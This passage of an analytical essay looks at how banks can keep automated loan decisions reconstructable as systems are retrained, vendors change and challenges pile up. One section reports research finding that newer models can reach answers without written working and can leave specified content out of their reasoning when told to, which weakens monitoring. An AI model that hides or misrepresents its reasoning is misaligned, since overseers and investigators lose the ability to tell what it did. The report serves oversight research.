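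Suppose everyone agrees that the model missed the applicant's income and that the clerk approved the refusal without opening the payslips. The bank blames the clerk, the clerk blames a workload that left no time to check, and the vendor points to a contract that disclaims liability for errors. A sensible rule would make the bank answer to the applicant and let it seek compensation from the vendor, since the bank chose the model and set the workload. The records would show how heavy the workload was, but the court would still need a rule making the bank responsible for it.

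## Raising the requirement as opacity accumulates

A rule that makes the bank answer for the refusal helps the applicant only while the bank can still find out what happened. In the 14 months before the challenge, people change the lending system many times for good reasons, and some of those changes unintentionally destroy evidence needed to reconstruct the decision of 3 March 2025.

### How fourteen months wear down a record

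The table fills in the invented case with dates and a few more events.

| When | What changes | What the bank could lose |
|---|---|---|
| April, July and October 2025, January 2026 | The bank retrains the scoring model | The March 2025 version, if the new file overwrites it |
| August 2025 | The engineer who wrote the conversion software leaves | Settings that nobody wrote down |
| November 2025 | The bank adds a fraud check before the score | Nothing about the March refusal, but later decisions have one more log to search |
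| February 2026 | The bank changes vendor | The old language model, the vendor's logs, and people who could explain them |
| April 2026 | The bank moves its archive to a new system | The links between files, if the case numbers don't carry over |

Most of these changes could make old decisions harder to reconstruct, but the bank can prevent this by archiving the right files before making the changes. The fraud check will make future decisions harder to reconstruct, so the bank will need not only archives but also people who understand how the check works.

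García-Maceiras calls the process "opacity drift" and concedes that his three categories of opacity describe a system only at one moment. *The HRAIS Chamber* adds that a system can keep performing well while the evidence behind its decisions deteriorates. A bank that monitors only its model's accuracy will therefore get no warning of this deterioration. The same paper says that reconstructibility "does not fail abruptly", a change from the abstract of *Tolerance for Opacity*. However, overwriting a single model file can still cause an abrupt loss.

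Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar process they call "diachronic erosion". They assigned 13 interview passages and eight passages from the literature to it, so practitioners recognise the problem. They also argue that opacity speeds it up, because documents and memories deteriorate faster when nobody fully understood the system from the start.

Small losses add up quickly. Suppose each change leaves an old decision recoverable with a probability of 98%, independently of the other changes. After 24 changes, fewer than two a month, the probability is

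0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62.

The bank can no longer reconstruct 38% of its old decisions, though each change looked safe. After 35 changes, that share exceeds half. To still be able to reconstruct 95% after 24 changes, the bank could lose only about one decision in 470 with each change.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If every change endangers the same 2% of decisions, such as those with handwritten documents, 98% survive, but only 52% survive if every change destroys a different 2%. A bank could measure its own survival rate by running drills on refusals from the same month after three, six and 12 months. It should draw new cases each time, because a team that has already reconstructed a refusal knows where to find the records.

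### Whether capacity should rise in proportion

García-Maceiras's remedy is "symmetry", which means that the capacity to reconstruct decisions must grow in proportion to opacity. This fits his threshold formula, in which doubling a system's opacity doubles the capacity it needs if its criticality stays the same.

It fits less well with his claim that rising opacity puts progressively greater strain on a bank's means of reconstructing decisions. If strain grows faster than opacity, increasing capacity in proportion to opacity eventually falls short.

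Suppose opacity comes only from the number of components, and an investigator needs one hour to check each connection between two of them. The bank starts with four components and allows nine hours per decision, then raises the allowance in proportion to the number of components.

| Components | Hours allowed | Hours needed if the components form a chain | Hours needed if every component is connected to every other |
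|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 18 | 7 | 28 |
| 16 | 36 | 15 | 120 |

The proportional rule is more than enough for a chain, but it already fails at eight components in a fully connected system. The loan system is close to a chain, because the payslips go through conversion, scoring and approval in order. A group of AI agents that can all call each other is closer to a fully connected system. A single ratio of capacity to opacity is therefore unlikely to fit every bank.

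He could reply that "proportionately" means "by as much as the bank needs". The rule would then be right, but the bank could not use it to work out how much to add.

### Three policies for a changing system

A bank can apply the proportional rule before making a change, which is an advantage even if the rule's exact ratio is wrong. When the bank plans the fraud check, it can budget for another log and another trained investigator. But a supervisor cannot enforce the ratio, because there is no scale for measuring either opacity or capacity.

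A fixed drill standard avoids that problem. The supervisor might set every bank the same pass rate, such as 95% of refusals, whether it uses a points table or a network of agents. A bank with a more complicated system would have to add whatever capacity it needed to pass. The weakness of this policy is that a drill may reveal a loss too late to reverse it, as when a bank discovers in May 2026 that it overwrote its March 2025 model.

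The third policy is to halt all changes until capacity catches up. That would stop the bank from adding components it can't yet trace, but staff would still leave and vendors would still withdraw models. A halt could also hurt applicants by keeping a known fault in place, such as conversion software that misses second payslips. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, reject a halt to all updates because a model fits its environment less and less well as conditions change.

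The fixed standard is the best of the three as a legal requirement, with a limited halt for banks that fail it. A failing bank could not add components until it passed, but it could still repair errors and security flaws if it archived the old version first. The proportional rule would still be useful for planning, since a new component needs a budget for reconstruction as well as installation.

### Update opacity

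Retraining also creates a problem that good archives don't solve. Suppose the applicant applies again in May 2026 with the same income, debts and documents, and the retrained model returns 604 instead of 583. The bank can replay both versions and confirm both scores, but its experts may still be unable to explain why the new version scores the same application differently. Joshua Hatherley named this problem "update opacity" in 2025.

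Ferrario and Hatherley trace it to three causes. The bank may never have recorded what changed, the clerk may not have access to the information, or it may be too technical for the clerk to use. They are mainly concerned with the person who relies on the system. Over months, a clerk learns which summaries to trust and which to check. After an update, those habits may no longer suit the model, even if the model has improved.

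The law allows such updates, even though they can change how a model behaves. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) if its purpose changes or if an unplanned change affects its compliance. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't require a new one.

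Telling users about every update would bury them in notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for choosing which ones to disclose:

1. Before launch, the provider lists what it means for the system to work properly, such as accuracy, robustness and effective human oversight, and decides how to measure each item.
2. At any time *t*, these measurements form a list of numbers, **m**(*t*).
3. A function sorts each list into one of a few levels. In their simplest example, which measures only accuracy, the boundaries are 0.68 and 0.9.
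4. If an update moves the system to another level, the provider must escalate the matter, for example by restoring the old version or reassessing the system.
5. If the level stays the same, the provider calculates the distance Δ between the new measurements and those at launch, for instance by adding up the absolute differences.
6. If Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*t*)) > ε, where *t*₀ is the launch and ε is a threshold set for that system, the provider discloses the update.

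The rule can detect gradual change because it compares each update with the launch version. Suppose the threshold is five percentage points, and each of the bank's four retrainings raises the refusal rate for applicants over 60 by two points. Comparing each version only with the previous one would never reach the threshold. But after the third retraining the rate is six points higher than at launch, so the bank has to tell its clerks.

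The same feature would cause a problem if a fifth retraining brought the refusal rate back to where it started. The distance would be zero, so the bank would disclose nothing, even though clerks used to the higher rate would see it drop by eight points. The rule should therefore also compare each update with the last version that users were told about.

Averages can hide changes too. If an update reverses 100 refusals and 100 approvals, the overall refusal rate stays the same. To detect this, the bank could run a fixed set of old applications through each new version and count how many decisions change. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the measurements and thresholds to each provider, and they have not tested the rule on a working system.

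### The stroke example

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with a hypothetical system for emergency stroke care. It uses brain scans and details such as the patient's age and the time since symptoms began to recommend treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or monitoring them. Doctors have minutes to act, so they rely on their experience of how the system behaves.

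After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners slightly changes the images. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall accuracy improves a little, and the system stays at its highest level. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and borderline cases flip between treatment and transfer more often.

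Under the proposed rule, the provider would put a short notice on the screen where doctors see the recommendation. It would give the date of the update and warn that "transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". Doctors could tap it once to see which recommendations had changed and in which direction, while auditors would get a full technical log. This works only if the provider measures transfer rates by age. A provider that tracked only overall accuracy would see a small improvement and might disclose nothing.

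Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it follows a recommendation to monitor a patient who needed a transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff at launch, but neither can prove that the doctor knew what had changed. If the provider had disclosed the update and the hospital had acknowledged it, there would be a record of who knew what. If the provider had judged the change too small to disclose, it would have to answer for that judgement.

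Such a record would help an investigator, but it wouldn't settle the case. The update made transfers of elderly patients more common, so it doesn't obviously explain a missed transfer. The investigator would have to run the patient's scan through both versions to see whether the recommendation had changed. An acknowledgement is also weak evidence that the doctor understood the notice, since a doctor in a hurry may dismiss it without reading it. A hospital could even use the acknowledgement to shift the blame onto the doctor.

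### Authorisation that lapses

In García-Maceiras's proposal, the HRAIS Chamber, the internal committee that would require a Reconstruction File, approves a particular configuration of model, data, thresholds and controls. The approval lapses if that configuration "materially changes", if the bank breaks a condition, or if decisions become harder to reconstruct. The bank must then return to the committee with up-to-date evidence.

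In the loan case, the approval that covered the March 2025 model might have lapsed at the first retraining. The committee would have asked for the old version's file before approving the new one, while the bank still had it. The scheme's main attraction is that it forces someone to check the records before a change destroys them.

García-Maceiras doesn't define a material change. If every retraining counts, a bank that retrains each of its 200 high-risk systems quarterly would need 800 committee approvals a year, about three every working day. A decision is valid only if the technical, risk, legal and business members all take part. He recognises that the volume could turn the committee into a bottleneck or make its reviews superficial.

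Ferrario and Hatherley's threshold could reduce the committee's load by sending it only large changes in behaviour, but it would miss some of the changes that matter most for reconstruction. A retraining that hardly affects any score can still overwrite the previous model. The bank should therefore check both whether it can still restore the old version and whether the system now behaves differently. Software could do the first check automatically by confirming that the archived file exists and matches its hash.

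A lapse also has no effect if nobody notices the change. For its own scoring model, the bank can have software compare the running version with the approved one and block any version that differs. A vendor may update a hosted language model without notice, so the bank could send it the same test documents every day and look for changes in the facts it returns. This would reveal only updates that changed the results for those documents.

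### Events that should trigger a new drill

García-Maceiras suggests reviews after significant model updates, changes in outsourcing, a rise in overrides, a failed internal reconstruction, and complaints or supervisory inquiries about particular cases. The table turns these into drills and adds several events that could put old records at risk.

| Event | What to reconstruct |
|---|---|
| The bank retrains or replaces a model | Decisions made with the version it has just replaced |
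| The bank changes a cut-off or lending rule | Decisions from the last days of the old rule |
| The bank adds a component or data source | New decisions that passed through it |
| A vendor is about to leave or withdraw a model | Decisions that used the vendor's system, while the bank still has access |
| Someone on whom an earlier drill depended leaves | The same kind of decision, without that person's help |
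| A reorganisation moves responsibility for a system | Decisions from before the move, including who answers for them now |
| The bank moves its archive | The oldest decisions that someone could still challenge |
| Clerks override the model more often | Overridden decisions |
| The bank fails to answer a complaint or inquiry | Other decisions with the same gap |
| Six months pass without any of these events | A random sample, since archives can decay unnoticed |

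For planned changes, the bank should run the drill while the old system is still available. If the drill fails in January 2026, the bank can still ask the vendor for the missing logs before the contract ends in February.

These drills can be small because they are meant to detect sudden, widespread losses. Three random drills have an 87.5% chance of revealing a change that has made half of the old decisions unrecoverable, but only a 14% chance if it has affected 5% of them. The bank therefore still needs its larger regular sample to detect slow decline.

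### Whether newer models leave less to reconstruct

A change of model can weaken the evidence even if the bank archives everything. On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models before their release, published evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

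According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers have no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

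The first finding makes a model's written steps weaker evidence of how it reached its answer, even for a task such as adding up six months of irregular pay. A newer model may do the addition without writing anything, or write tidy steps that played no part in the result. If the bank's new vendor supplies a more capable model, the summaries may improve while the reasoning stored with them becomes less informative.

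The rest of the decision record is less affected. The bank can still store the documents, the prompt and the summary, and it can still change a payslip and rerun the model. These methods don't rely on the model's account of itself.

Monitoring is also a different task from reconstruction. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces a May report based on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor may have seconds to stop a harmful action, while an investigator can spend a month on one refusal and run the model 100 times. So evidence that monitors miss more doesn't show that investigators will fail equally often. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts understanding an incident afterwards as part of oversight, and this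 too will be harder for an investigator who has only a log of actions and unreliable reasoning.

### When everyone asks at once

So far, the bank has faced one challenge at a time. Suppose its team can reconstruct ten decisions a month, which is enough in a normal year. Then a newspaper reports that the conversion software misses second payslips, and 500 applicants challenge their refusals in the same week. The team would need 50 months to reconstruct those decisions, even if no more challenges arrived.

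The delay would also destroy evidence. If the bank kept making changes at the earlier rate of 24 every 14 months, each with a 2% chance of making a given decision unrecoverable, only about 18% of the remaining cases would be recoverable by the fiftieth month. Over the whole period, the team would reconstruct about 230 of the 500 decisions. The bank should therefore copy the records of all 500 to a protected archive as soon as the challenges arrive.

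The calculation is too pessimistic if the cases share a cause. Once the bank has shown how the software lost one applicant's second income, it can search the stored payslips for the same error and correct hundreds of refusals without reconstructing each in full. It would still have to examine separately the cases that the error doesn't explain.

García-Maceiras's *Systemic Opacity Risk* (2026) extends this problem to the whole banking system. Each bank may be able to reconstruct its own decisions in normal times, but they may all fail to do so if courts, supervisors and customers demand answers at once. He compares this to a liquidity crisis, in which each bank sensibly holds on to its cash and lending stops as a result.

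A shared vendor makes a joint failure more likely. Suppose ten banks each plan to reconstruct ten decisions a month, and every reconstruction needs an old log from the same vendor, which can retrieve 40 logs a month. Any bank that ran a drill alone would pass, because the vendor could supply its ten logs. If all ten banks asked in the same month, they would need 100 logs and get 40, so each could complete only four reconstructions on average. If the vendor had lost its archive, no bank could complete any.

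In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make a parallel argument about harm. In their model, many AI agents rely on the same underlying AI model, so a fault in it can affect all of them at once. Adding more agents doesn't dilute that risk the way it would if their faults were independent. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the risk. Their numbers are illustrative and they don't study reconstruction, but their reasoning also applies to a shared archive.

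Sharing has advantages too. One large vendor may keep better logs than ten small ones. Common record formats make it easier to combine evidence from several firms, which regulators struggled to do after the flash crash of 2010. García-Maceiras worries that if all banks adopt the same documentation practices, they will have the same blind spots. That is possible, but banks can use a common format without storing their only copies in the same place.

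He describes systemic opacity risk as a concept and offers no measurements. He suggests that supervisors watch for four kinds of similarity between banks: shared infrastructure, similar models, standardised governance and common data sources. This monitoring would show how much the banks have in common, but not whether these similarities stop them from reconstructing decisions.

To test that, a supervisor would need to know how many reconstructions each bank can finish in a month, how that number changes under pressure, and which vendors each reconstruction depends on. It could then run two rounds of drills with similar cases and deadlines, first at one bank at a time and then at all of them in the same week. If García-Maceiras is right, the banks should do worse in the joint round, and the results of those that share a vendor should drop the most. If the results are about the same, even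 with enough cases to strain the banks and their vendors, the danger is probably smaller than he fears.
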